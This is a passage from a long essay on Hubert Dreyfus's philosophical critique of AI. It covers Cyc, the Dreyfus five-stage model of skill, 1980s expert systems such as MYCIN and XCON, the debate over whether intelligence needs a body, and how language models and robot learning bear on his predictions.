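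Dreyfus answered the reviewers in the same issue, and the exchange did not change his mind. In the 1998 article he wrote that the problem of common-sense knowledge was "misformulated from the ground up". He still held that common sense is know-how, with no hidden list of beliefs to write down, and that better logic therefore could not help.

McCarthy was right that the field was still producing results, and the narrow frame problem does have good solutions. But Dreyfus's complaint was that no one had shown how a program would get common sense and find the relevant part of it, and better rules of inference didn't explain that. McCarthy's reply that hard sciences take time was reasonable, but it meant the dispute couldn't be settled until someone wrote the knowledge down.

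### Cyc

In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter by hand the common-sense knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because their readers already have it. Cyc began at a research consortium in Texas and moved to Lenat's own company, Cycorp, ten years later. Lenat (1995) gives examples of this knowledge: you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, you have two lumps of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and doing its own experiments.

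An article quoted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* reports that he expected the project to take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with little chance of success. By the early 1990s he put the chance at 60 per cent.

In his 1992 introduction, Dreyfus argued that Cyc would fail. One reason was that knowing about gifts is partly a skill. Returning an identical present straight away is an insult in some societies, and a person with good social sense can invent a new kind of gift that everyone recognises as right. Another reason was the relevance problem. The more people know about a situation, the more easily they think of what matters in it, but a program with more facts has more to search. Lenat planned to wait until searches became slow, find out what knowledge people use to narrow them down, and add that too. Dreyfus thought this would only give the program more facts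 to search. He expected the whole attempt to be over by the end of the century.

Cyc grew far beyond the original plan. In 1986 Lenat thought it would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and perhaps twice that. It had about a million entries by 1994 and more than 24 million by 2017. Exceptions added to the work. In a passage reprinted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, the writer David Auerbach explains that Cyc could not simply store the fact that cats have four legs, because some have lost one. According to Auerbach, Lenat later said that Cyc would need 100 million entries to reason like a person. Rules and entries are not quite the same thing, but the goal was clearly much further away than Lenat had first thought.

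The company did find customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among them. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. The program found from an old organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and it had a common-sense rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. But for each new customer, Cycorp's staff still had to interview experts and enter what they said, more than thirty years after Lenat had hoped to build a program that would learn by reading.

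Later assessments disagree about Cyc's worth. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it a "magnificent experiment", although he had never managed to use Cyc himself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, wrote that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done", even if Cyc was not the way to do it. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc*, a more recent account and the harshest and most detailed, found no evidence that the system had general intelligence and blamed the company's secrecy for making matters worse. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Liu's main figures: about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, without the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting.

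Dreyfus's forecast about Cyc was right, apart from the date, but his reasons are harder to judge. Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it failed because it could not find the relevant facts, because it still lacked too many facts, or because some of what people know cannot be put into sentences. Dreyfus would have given the first and third explanations, and Lenat the second.

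The record is strong evidence that people cannot, in practice, give a machine common sense by writing it down as facts and rules. Some of the best researchers tried for decades, and their programs worked only where somebody had decided in advance what could matter. This does not prove the task is impossible, and Dreyfus acknowledged in 1992 that nobody had such a proof. It is also not evidence against digital computers in general, since programs trained on large amounts of text can now answer whether the waitress was wearing clothes, although nobody entered that fact by hand.

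## Expert skill and the expert systems of the 1980s

While Lenat was trying to give a machine the knowledge that everybody has, a larger group of researchers built expert systems, programs that held only the knowledge of a few specialists. A programmer interviewed a doctor, a geologist or an engineer and turned the answers into rules, which the program applied to new cases. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known advocate of the approach, thought such a program needed only the facts in a field's textbooks and the rules of thumb its practitioners pick up. A program that diagnoses infections doesn't have to know about birthday presents, so the problem of common sense seemed avoidable.

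The brothers thought this was a mistake about specialists. They based their objection on an account of how people learn a skill.

### A learner driver in five stages

The United States Air Force paid for the first full version of this account as part of research on training pilots. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) took their examples from foreign languages, chess and flying, and named the stages novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. By *Mind over Machine* (1986), they had added an advanced beginner stage after novice and dropped mastery. Mastery had referred only to the moments when an expert is too absorbed to monitor what he is doing, not to a higher ability. The example of the learner driver belongs to the later version, which Stuart Dreyfus (2004) summarised in *The Five-Stage Model of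 Adult Skill Acquisition*.

As a novice, the driver learns rules about things she can recognise without knowing how to drive. She can read a speedometer, so her instructor tells her to shift into second gear at ten miles an hour. She follows the rule much as a computer follows a program. If she shifts at that speed on a hill or with a heavy load, the car stalls, because the rule doesn't account for either.

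As an advanced beginner, she also uses cues from the situation. She shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing and down when it sounds as if it is straining. A list of features cannot define these sounds, so she has to learn them from examples. She also learns from examples to tell a drunk or distracted driver from one who is impatient but alert.

Soon she notices more than she can deal with, and driving becomes exhausting. She becomes competent by choosing a plan, which determines what to attend to and what to ignore. Leaving the freeway on a curved ramp, she thinks about her speed, not her gears. She considers the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, and decides that she is going too fast. She must then choose whether to ease off the accelerator, take her foot off it or brake. No instructor can list every situation and the right plan for it, so she feels responsible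 for her choice, and is relieved if she gets round the bend or shaken if she starts to skid.

The Dreyfus brothers thought that further progress depends on emotional involvement. Suppose a driver overtakes dangerously, and only another driver's quick reaction prevents a crash. She could adopt a stricter rule about overtaking, but the brothers expected that she would then remain competent and timid. Or she could let the fright sink in without analysing it, and gradually come to respond differently in similar situations. Their main support was Patricia Benner's research on nurses, which found that trainees who stayed detached stopped improving and eventually burned out.

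A proficient driver approaching a bend in the rain feels at once that she is going too fast. She no longer works this out from her speed and the angle of the road, but she still has to decide whether to brake or ease off. Once she is an expert, she lifts her foot off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount without deciding to. She has learned to distinguish situations that a proficient driver treats as the same, and each now prompts its own response.

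Stuart Dreyfus wrote that the expert "does not even think", but in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, an essay from about 1997, he and his brother added that the best experts do reflect when they have time. These experts ask whether they are seeing the situation in the right way, and may consult someone who sees it differently. In the brothers' view, the experts do not go back to calculating with rules.

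### Do experts follow hidden rules?

Feigenbaum argued that experts find it hard to state their rules because they no longer attend to them. People learning to tie their shoes think hard about every step. With practice, he wrote, the knowledge is "compiled", like a program that a computer has translated into a faster form. On this view, an expert driver still follows rules, but quickly and without noticing.

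Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984), in *Mindless Machines*, drew the opposite conclusion from Feigenbaum's own interviews with experts. When Feigenbaum suggested a rule, the expert usually agreed, then added that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge was then in danger of becoming "ten thousand special cases". The brothers replied that expertise consists of these special cases. In their view, an expert recognises that a situation resembles one of the thousands he has been in, and does what worked before. When an interviewer presses him for rules, he falls back on the ones he learned in school. A program that applies those rules quickly and without mistakes can beat a beginner, but it will be competent at best.

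The weak step in the argument is the inference that experts follow no rules because they notice none. McCarthy objected in 1986, much as Papert had, that people may notice no steps when they recognise a likeness even if their brains go through some. The brothers had already conceded in the Air Force report that no argument in principle ruled out stored rules, although they saw no experimental evidence for them either. Twelve years after that report, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, still called the rule-based picture implausible but "not provably mistaken".

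### Kaplan's sums and other evidence

The brothers relied mostly on what skilled people report. Experienced pilots told them that they no longer felt they were controlling an aircraft, only that they were flying. If the pilots stopped to reflect on what they were doing, they flew worse.

They also cited a few experiments. In one, psychologists gave 24 people a logic puzzle in two forms. In the abstract form, participants had to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule connecting arbitrary symbols, and 7 got it right. In the concrete form, they played postal workers checking that every sealed letter had a fivepenny stamp, and 22 got it right. Familiar material clearly helped them reason, but this is only weak evidence against the view that people reason by following rules, because familiar material might make rules easier to follow.

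In another study, judges followed the published guidelines when setting bail in a laboratory, but in court they mostly followed the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. The Dreyfus brothers took this as a warning that laboratory experiments can hide how experts work. The example is awkward for them, though, because "do what the probation officer recommends" is a very simple rule.

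Their most striking evidence was a test that Stuart carried out with Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess. Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers read out to him at about one a second. The brothers reported that he "more than held his own" over a series of games. They reasoned that the sums took up the part of his mind that analyses, so he must have been playing by intuition alone.

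Gobet and Chassy pointed out in *Expertise and Intuition* that the brothers did not make clear how much stronger Kaplan was than his opponent, whether he played differently without the sums, or whether the setting disturbed his opponent. These details matter because Kaplan could have won even if the sums had harmed his play. If he was normally 100 rating points better than the other master and the adding lowered his playing strength by 50, he would still have been the favourite. To measure the effect, Stuart would have had to compare the same two players with and without the sums, and then repeat the test with other pairs.

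Trevor Robbins and colleagues ran more careful experiments in the 1990s, in which players solved tactical positions while doing a second task. Repeating a word aloud made no difference, but players chose much worse moves when they had to produce random sequences, which takes continual attention. Strong players were affected as much as weak ones, though the five-stage model suggests they should have been affected less because they depend less on analysis. The brothers could have answered that tactical puzzles are positions where even experts stop to calculate. Gobet and Chassy doubt that this helps, since nearly every game between masters includes such positions.

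Results on fast chess support part of the brothers' view. Gobet and Chassy cite a study in which players' ratings at normal speed, which averages about three minutes a move, accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in their results at about five seconds a move. Most of the difference between strong and weak players therefore remains when there is almost no time to think, but not all of it. When Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, with much less time for each move, he performed at a rating of about 2650 instead of 2750. Some psychologists called this drop slight, while others noted that a player with the lower rating would have ranked around sixtieth in the world. Montero (2018), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, argued from players' reports and two small studies that people deliberate consciously even when they have one minute for a whole game.

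### Patterns plus search

Chase and Simon drew a different account of intuition from their memory experiments on chess players. In their view, experts, like beginners, can attend to only one thing at a time and hold only a few items in short-term memory, and they look ahead by the same methods. Experts differ in their store of familiar patterns. A certain arrangement of pawns around the king, for example, reminds a master of a bishop sacrifice. The idea comes at once, as in Hubert's "zeroing in", but the master then checks it by looking ahead, and recognises further patterns in the positions he imagines.

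Simon's account was closer to the brothers' than his quarrel with Hubert suggests. In the 1992 article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus observed that Simon himself had given up explaining expertise as unconscious problem solving. They still rejected his idea that experts keep their cases in memory as separate items and compare new situations with them. They held that the rules a beginner learns affect how later experience changes the brain, but that nobody could find either the rules or the cases in an expert's brain, only altered connections between cells. (Neural networks that learn skills from examples work in a similar way.)

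The brothers also objected that a chess position contains several familiar patterns, each of which may suggest a different move, and that Simon had not explained how a player settles on one. Gobet and Chassy accept that Simon's theory had gaps. They add larger patterns called templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary, rather like Minsky's frames. A program called CHREST learned such templates from masters' games and used them to move a simulated eye around the board. The eye rested on each point for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for human masters.

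A related program, CHUMP, chose its moves by pattern recognition alone and played badly. Gobet and Chassy attributed this to its inability to look ahead. That explanation now seems incomplete, because a DeepMind chess network reached grandmaster level against humans without using search. CHUMP may have had too few patterns, or the wrong kind.

Gobet and Chassy's other objections concern the five stages. In physics, beginners group problems by surface features, such as whether they involve a slope, while experts group them by the law that solves them. These learners move towards abstraction, whereas the brothers had described learning as a move from abstract rules to concrete cases. There is also little evidence of distinct stages. A nurse or doctor can be expert with one kind of patient and hesitant with another. The brothers accepted this, but it makes the stages a loose description rather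 than a sequence that a whole person goes through.

In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) briefly showed positions to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, and asked which side stood better. The stronger players judged more accurately. This supports the idea that experts grasp a position as a whole, but both theories predict that, so the result doesn't favour either of them.

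### How MYCIN used a rule

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford wrote MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections of the blood and, later, on meningitis. It had about 500 rules. One of them, in plain English, was:

*If the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.*

"Gram-negative" means that the bacterium does not hold a violet dye that laboratories use to sort bacteria. A specialist supplied the figure 0.6, which is a certainty factor on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

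MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule that concluded with an organism's identity and tried to establish whether each rule's conditions were met. If other rules could settle a condition, it applied those, and otherwise it asked the doctor. A doctor who didn't see why a question mattered could type "why", and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

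Suppose the doctor is certain about the dye and the shape but only 0.8 sure that the organism can grow without oxygen. MYCIN takes the least certain condition and multiplies, so this rule contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Another rule gives 0.7 for Bacteroides if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the organism probably entered through the gut. MYCIN combines the two like this:

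0.48 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.844

The second rule closes 70 per cent of the gap between 0.48 and certainty. Further evidence can raise the figure, but never above 1.

A novice can use all these conditions. A technician has already looked through the microscope and reported "rod", and a doctor has decided how the organism probably got into the body. MYCIN reasoned from what people had perceived and entered.

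### How the programs performed

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN. For ten patients with meningitis, they collected treatment plans from MYCIN, doctors at Stanford and a medical student, along with the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from elsewhere judged each plan without knowing who or what had produced it, which gave every prescriber 80 ratings.

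| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 |
| Five specialists in infectious disease | 34 to 50 |
| Doctor training in infectious disease | 48 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 36 |
| Medical student | 24 |

MYCIN did slightly better than the best specialist, though the test covered only ten patients. The judges also disagreed a good deal, since no prescriber satisfied them more than 65 per cent of the time. The doctors worked from written summaries and never saw the patients, so they lacked some of what the Dreyfus brothers thought experts rely on. Even so, MYCIN was clearly better than a beginner using textbook rules.

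The brothers mention MYCIN in their 1984 article but not this test. They report results for Internist-I, a program that covered all of internal medicine. In 19 difficult cases with 43 diagnoses confirmed by pathologists, Internist-I missed 18 diagnoses, hospital doctors missed 15 and a group of experts missed 8. These results fit the brothers' view that such programs stop short of expertise, although Internist-I missed only three more diagnoses than the hospital doctors.

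They also corrected a television report that Prospector, a program for finding minerals, had discovered molybdenum on a mountain in Washington State. The program's users had given it data about a known deposit, and it had mapped the parts where nobody had drilled. Later drilling showed that the map was largely right, but the metal lay too deep to be worth mining.

XCON was the great commercial success among expert systems. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who worked on logic) wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold computers in many combinations of parts. XCON checked each order, added any missing parts, such as cables, and worked out where every part should go. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and it saved the company an estimated $25 million a year. In *Mind over Machine*, the Dreyfus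 brothers treated it as an exception that their account could explain. Even experienced staff had no intuitive feel for fitting the parts together and worked through each order by rules, so a program could match them.

### "No program will ever surpass those experts"

The Dreyfus brothers had made a much stronger prediction in 1984, that no program using rules taken from experts would ever surpass those experts. Their longest example was Samuel's checkers program, which after 35 years could beat any amateur but had lost six postal games to the world champion. They also cited David Levy, a chess master who had bet £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet, and in 1984 he beat the reigning computer champion four games to none. Levy then decided that a computer victory over the human world champion was much further away than he had thought, but Deep Blue achieved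 it thirteen years later.

Deep Blue doesn't quite refute the prediction, because it won mainly by searching rather than by applying grandmasters' rules. A better counterexample already existed in 1984. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he calculated a simple formula that weighted the scores as that clinician seemed to. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they modeled. A formula applies the same weights every time, whereas people get tired or distracted.

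The Dreyfus brothers could be completely right about how experts think and still be wrong in their prediction, since a program may do better by a method that no expert uses. Goldberg's formulas, MYCIN and XCON all worked on cases that somebody had already reduced to a short list of facts. The prediction is more plausible for skills like driving, where the hard part is seeing what the facts are.

### Why the market shrank

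By the mid-1980s, large companies were setting up AI departments and buying special software and machines. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared expectations for AI with the results of real projects and found the expectations unrealistic. They thought flamboyant names such as "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had helped to inflate them. Researchers were already nervous. In a panel discussion printed in *AI Magazine* (1985), one speaker described a possible "AI Winter" but did not think it very likely.

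The downturn began about two years later, and much of it had little to do with how experts think. Many developers used Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same kind of software for much less, and the makers of Lisp machines lost most of their customers. The US Defense Department's research agency also cut its spending on AI.

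XCON was also a burden to maintain. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and DEC's staff changed roughly half of them every year because the company kept releasing new products. MYCIN never went into routine use, despite its good results. A consultation took up to half an hour of typing, and the program ran on a large research computer with no connection to hospital records.

Grandon Gill followed up a group of early commercial expert systems in a study published in 1995. About a third were still thriving in 1992, and companies had abandoned or stopped using most of the others. Gill found that this was usually because users had not accepted the system, its developers had left, nobody had planned for maintenance, or the company had changed its priorities, rather than because of poor technical performance.

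The five-stage model explains only some of the failures of expert systems. It accounts for why interviews with experts were so slow and produced so many exceptions, and why Internist-I fell behind specialists in a field as broad as internal medicine. A rival explanation for these failures is that experts do follow rules but have far more of them than anyone had time to collect. MYCIN's bad advice about cholera was a different kind of failure, caused by a lack of ordinary knowledge about patients rather than a lack of expert intuition.

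In an essay from about 1997, Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted that the expert-system companies had "almost all gone out of business". The closures are weak evidence for their model of expert skill, since cheaper computers and neglected maintenance would have closed many of these companies even if experts did follow rules. Rule-based programs also outlived the companies, for example in banking and tax software, usually under other names. When an interviewer for the Computer History Museum (2020) asked Feigenbaum and other pioneers whether anyone still used the term "expert systems", one of them replied that there were still conferences.

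## Whether intelligence needs a body and needs of its own

Expert systems such as MYCIN relied on people for perception, and Hubert Dreyfus thought programs that did so would never reach general intelligence. In Part III of his 1972 book, he argued that perception depends on having a body, and that things matter to people because people have needs. He concluded that a digital computer following heuristic rules could have neither the right kind of body nor the right kind of needs, even with wheels and arms.

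### Wholes before parts

Dreyfus argued that people's idea of a whole object affects how its details look, so they don't recognise things by collecting neutral details and adding them up. His example was a hazy film on an apple, which looks like dust if you think the apple is wax and like moisture if you think it is fresh. Similarly, listeners hear the same sound as different vowels or consonants, depending on the meaning they expect.

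The idea of the whole can be vague. Someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake tastes neither water nor milk at first, and may want to spit the mouthful out. Once he thinks of milk, he can tell whether it is fresh or sour. He thinks of milk rather than petrol because he is having a meal, which already limits what he expects.

Following Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus located this kind of expectation in the body. To feel that a cloth is silk, a person has to move a hand over it in a certain way and anticipate how it will feel. People also take what they see and what they touch to be the same object without comparing the two. Dreyfus thought a computer would need a list of features for each sense and a way of matching the lists.

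Dreyfus inferred that a digital computer has to start with definite details and build the whole from them, because it takes in each item of information explicitly or not at all. He allowed that a program could try a series of guesses to see which best fitted the data. But the guesses and the data would both be definite from the start, whereas in people each helps to determine the other.

### Needs that people discover by satisfying them

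What people notice and ignore depends on what they are doing, and what they do ultimately depends on what they need. A programmer might try to copy this by giving a program a list of goals, each weighted by importance. Dreyfus replied that a program would consult such a list only at set points, to measure its progress and choose the next step, whereas a person's concerns affect what he notices all the time.

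Dreyfus also thought that nobody could write a list of human needs, because needs are not definite until something satisfies them. He took this idea from the philosopher Samuel Todes, who called the first satisfaction of a need a "creative discovery". A restless person doesn't know what he lacks. He tries things until one relieves the restlessness, and then it seems that he needed it all along.

Dreyfus's main example is a man who falls in love. The man did not need this particular woman before he met her, but now he does, and he sees himself as someone who had always lacked this relationship. Dreyfus thought that whole cultures change in a similar way, as when Christianity made possible a kind of love that was impossible in ancient Greece. He concluded that a digital machine could not simulate needs that start out indeterminate, because it exists only as "a series of determinate states".

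The argument mixes descriptions of people with inferences about machines. It also moves between what intelligence requires and what it is to be human:

| Step | Kind of claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People usually take in a whole before its parts | Description | Intelligence |
| 2. Bodily skill makes this possible | Part description, part inference | Intelligence |
| 3. A digital computer has to start from definite details, so it cannot do the same | Inference | Intelligence |
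| 4. Things matter to people because of their tasks and, in the end, their needs | Description | Both |
| 5. People find out what they need by satisfying it | Description | Being human |
| 6. A machine of definite states cannot have such needs | Inference | Being human |
| 7. A digital computer therefore cannot fully match human intelligence | Inference | Moves from being human to intelligence |

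Step 6 rests on a confusion between a machine's state and what that state is about. Suppose a program has a number for discomfort and can try ten foods, all of which start with a score of zero. When a food lowers the discomfort, the program raises that food's score and becomes more likely to choose it again. After a thousand trials, it may choose the same food every time. Its state was definite throughout, yet it started with no preference for that food, and no programmer chose it. This is far simpler than falling in love, but it shows that definite states do not require definite needs. Step 3 has a similar weakness, since a program can weigh several uncertain ideas of the whole at once, as in the example of the knife and the lamp.

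By 1992 Dreyfus knew about programs that learn from rewards and thought them a small step in the right direction. He objected that a programmer still has to write a rule for how rewarding each result is. A game's score provides this rule, but everyday life has no score, and people don't need one because they feel directly, through their desires and emotions, how things are going. This objection is better than the one about determinate states. It concerns what a programmer can write down, and it leaves open whether a machine could learn the rule some other way.

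Step 7 depends on an argument that the book does not fully make. Dreyfus quotes N. S. Sutherland, a British experimental psychologist, who called hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain "parochial" because one can imagine an intelligently behaving system without them. Dreyfus answered that bodily needs give us our sense of the task at hand. That may be true of people, but a machine could get its tasks from another source.

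### The ping-pong robot

Dreyfus tested his view against a robot arm at MIT. To pick up a block, its program located the block and the hand in space, then brought them together. But some points close together in space are far apart for an arm. You don't scratch your back, for example, by reaching a little further than your ear. Each extra joint made the calculation longer, and to play ping-pong the program would have to finish calculating before the ball arrived. Dreyfus called the outlook "not very promising".

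Dreyfus thought people learn to move their hands without working out the geometry. Someone waves a hand about, happens to touch something, finds this satisfying and does it again. Skills presumably build up from there, and the person need not follow a formula for the movement any more than a cyclist does.

Papert had already replied to an earlier version of the argument, which appeared in a 1967 article. He wrote that whether a particular arm can move fast enough to intercept a ball was a routine technical problem, and that the reflections of Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty could not be relevant to it. His warning against introspection applied here too, since how the game feels to a player gives an engineer no evidence about whether a machine can return the ball.

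Papert was right about this. In 1988 Russell Andersson of Bell Laboratories published a book about a robot he had built that played ping-pong against people. The robot calculated where the ball would go and how to move its arm there in time, which was the method Dreyfus had doubted. Computers also turned out to be able to learn the way Dreyfus described, by "do that again". Many robots now learn to move by trying actions at random in a simulation and repeating the ones that work.

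### Madeleine

In the early 1990s a television series presented the opposing views of Dreyfus and Lenat, the founder of Cyc. It used the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, to challenge Dreyfus's claim that intelligence needs a body. She had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not read braille with her hands. Other people had read to her all her life, and she had become well informed and spoke fluently. The argument was that if she could acquire common sense from books, perhaps a computer could too.

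Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was not at all like a computer. She had physical and emotional feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that other people moved around in the world. She was also skilled at talking to people. He thought she could therefore imagine herself in the situations she heard about, and that she learned from them that way. Nobody had shown that she learned by storing facts and rules.

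The reply is fair up to a point, because one woman with a severe disability cannot show what a being with no body could learn. But it concedes a lot, since most of Part III is about moving, handling tools and exploring things with the hands, and Madeleine had done very little of that. According to Sacks, she had never used her hands for anything until she was 60, although they had normal feeling, and by then she had been intelligent and widely informed for decades. He asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach, and one day she reached for a bagel. Within a year she was modelling heads in clay.

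### Collins and the language community

Harry Collins, the sociologist who had reviewed Dreyfus's 1992 edition, thought the case pointed to something Dreyfus had overlooked. In *The New Orthodoxy*, he accepts that the bodies of a whole species shape its language. People talk about chairs as they do, for example, because most people can sit. But he denies that each speaker needs a typical body to learn the language. In his view, a speaker needs only enough of a body to take part in conversation, perhaps a brain, a larynx and ears.

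Collins and his colleagues tested this. Judges questioned colour-blind people and people with normal colour vision, and could not tell them apart by their answers. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colour. In another test, gravitational-wave physicists questioned a colleague and a sociologist who had spent years among them, and the sociologist passed as a physicist. These results show that people can talk expertly about things they cannot see or do, but not how little of a body would be enough, since everyone tested had a nearly complete human body. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger disputed what such tests prove.

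Collins also complained that Dreyfus discussed people and animals as if they posed the same problem. Staying upright on a bicycle is a matter of physics, and engineers have built machines that do it. Riding in traffic also requires knowing the country's conventions, which people pick up by living there. Collins could foresee artificial rabbits, but not an artificial member of a language community. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2007) predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation, unless someone found a way to embed it in social life. He expected the machine to need at most a minimal body.

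### Robots that took the advice

Some robot builders agreed with Dreyfus. In March 1986, graduate students at MIT's AI laboratory invited him to explain why AI researchers should read Heidegger. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) reviewed the results of such ideas at MIT and elsewhere.

Rodney Brooks had begun to build mobile robots without a stored map or a planner. Shakey's plans relied on a stored description of the room and failed if someone moved a chair before the robot had carried them out. Brooks connected sensors to motors in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. All the layers ran all the time, and a higher one could override those below it. If someone moved a chair, the sensors gave a different reading, and the robot had no stored description to correct. Brooks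 denied that he had got the idea from Heidegger but said Dreyfus was right about the body. A company he helped to found later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners.

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, took more from Heidegger. Their program Pengi played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi identified things by their role in what it was doing, such as the block it could kick at a penguin now, instead of labeling each block and tracking its position. Different blocks could fill the same role at different times. Dreyfus thought Agre had understood this aspect of Heidegger better than Dreyfus himself had.

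He still judged both projects to have failed as routes to human intelligence, largely because their designers had settled in advance what could matter. Brooks's robots responded to a few fixed features and did not learn, and in Pengi a rule set the response to each situation. Brooks and Daniel Dennett then planned a humanoid robot called Cog, which they hoped would speak, handle objects and explore its own abilities. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had made progress but had run short of graduate students.

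Dreyfus had more hope for the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded brain activity in rabbits as they sniffed. In Freeman's model, a rabbit's brain forms a pattern of activity for each smell that has mattered to the rabbit, and tends to settle into that pattern the way a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. When a hungry rabbit sniffs a carrot, its brain settles into a pattern that readies it to eat. Learning a new smell shifts all the existing patterns a little, so every experience affects how the rabbit responds to the next.

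Freeman ran his model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus accepted that such a model might explain how a brain finds things significant. This was a large change from 1972, when he had argued that a machine of determinate states could not do this. His remaining objection was practical. He wrote that to act intelligently in our world, the program would also need a model of a body very like ours, with our desires, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world". The objection assumes that a machine must find things significant the way people do before it can deal with them sensibly.

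### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Others called this Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve them, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly.

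Dreyfus had made the same observation sixteen years earlier, noting the irony that computers did best at the "higher" functions once thought uniquely human and worst at the kind of intelligence people share with animals. He deserves credit for this, although Simon had also expected reasoning to be automated long before flexible movement.

Moravec's paradox supports Dreyfus's view that perception and movement are hard. But Dreyfus also suggested that the higher forms of intelligence derive from the lower ones and depend on them. If a machine can have the higher forms without the lower, that dependence does not hold for machines. Moravec himself expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is a law. He thinks it reflects which problems researchers find worth working on, and so cannot be used to predict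 what will be hard next.

### What programs without bodies can do

Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text, are the clearest test of whether intelligence needs a body. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) explains that they run on physical computers but do not perceive and act from one place in a lasting world shared with others. A program can stop for an hour between two words and still produce the same answer, whereas a cook who stopped that long would find that the pan had boiled over. Even so, Shanahan calls language models highly proficient users of language. They also write much of the world's new software and prove new theorems.

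Dreyfus used speech recognition as one of his main examples of a skill that only beings with bodies could have, and in 1972 he thought further progress towards a machine that could take dictation was unlikely. In 2017 a Microsoft program with no body, which had learned from recordings, got about 5 per cent of the words wrong when transcribing recorded telephone calls, roughly the same as professional transcribers.

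Collins's prediction has fared little better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the model GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Collins could object that five minutes is too short for a well-designed test, but fluent programs still came before artificial rabbits, which he had expected to be easier to build.

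Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, as Dreyfus's defenders can point out, and this fits Collins's view that a language carries the experience of a whole species. But it shows only that the writers needed bodies, not that the machine does. Similarly, a language model can pick out what matters to people without anything having to matter to it. For example, it can explain why the death of a jockey's mother might affect a race without having a mother or a stake in the race. Whether anything could matter to a machine is an open question, but machines can do a great deal of intellectual work before anyone answers it.

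### Robots with trained networks

Dreyfus's account holds up better for robots. Engineers now often start with a network that has learned from text and pictures on the internet, then train it on recordings of people steering robots by remote control until it can turn camera images and a typed instruction into arm movements. The network learns about language before it learns to handle anything, which is the reverse of the order Dreyfus thought necessary.

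Google DeepMind and Sony have each built a robot that plays table tennis, and DeepMind has trained a network called Gemini Robotics to do tasks with two robot arms. The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a contest in which programs control a robot in simulated homes. The company Physical Intelligence tested its network on everyday chores that a roboticist had proposed as a kind of Olympics for robots.

| Robot or contest | Task | Result |
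|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's table-tennis robot, 2024 | 29 matches against people | Won 13: all against beginners, 55% against intermediate players, none against advanced ones |
| Gemini Robotics, 2025 | Long tasks such as packing a lunch box, after thousands of demonstrations | 79% success on average |
| BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2025 | 50 household chores in simulation | Best entry scored 26%, with credit for partly finished chores |
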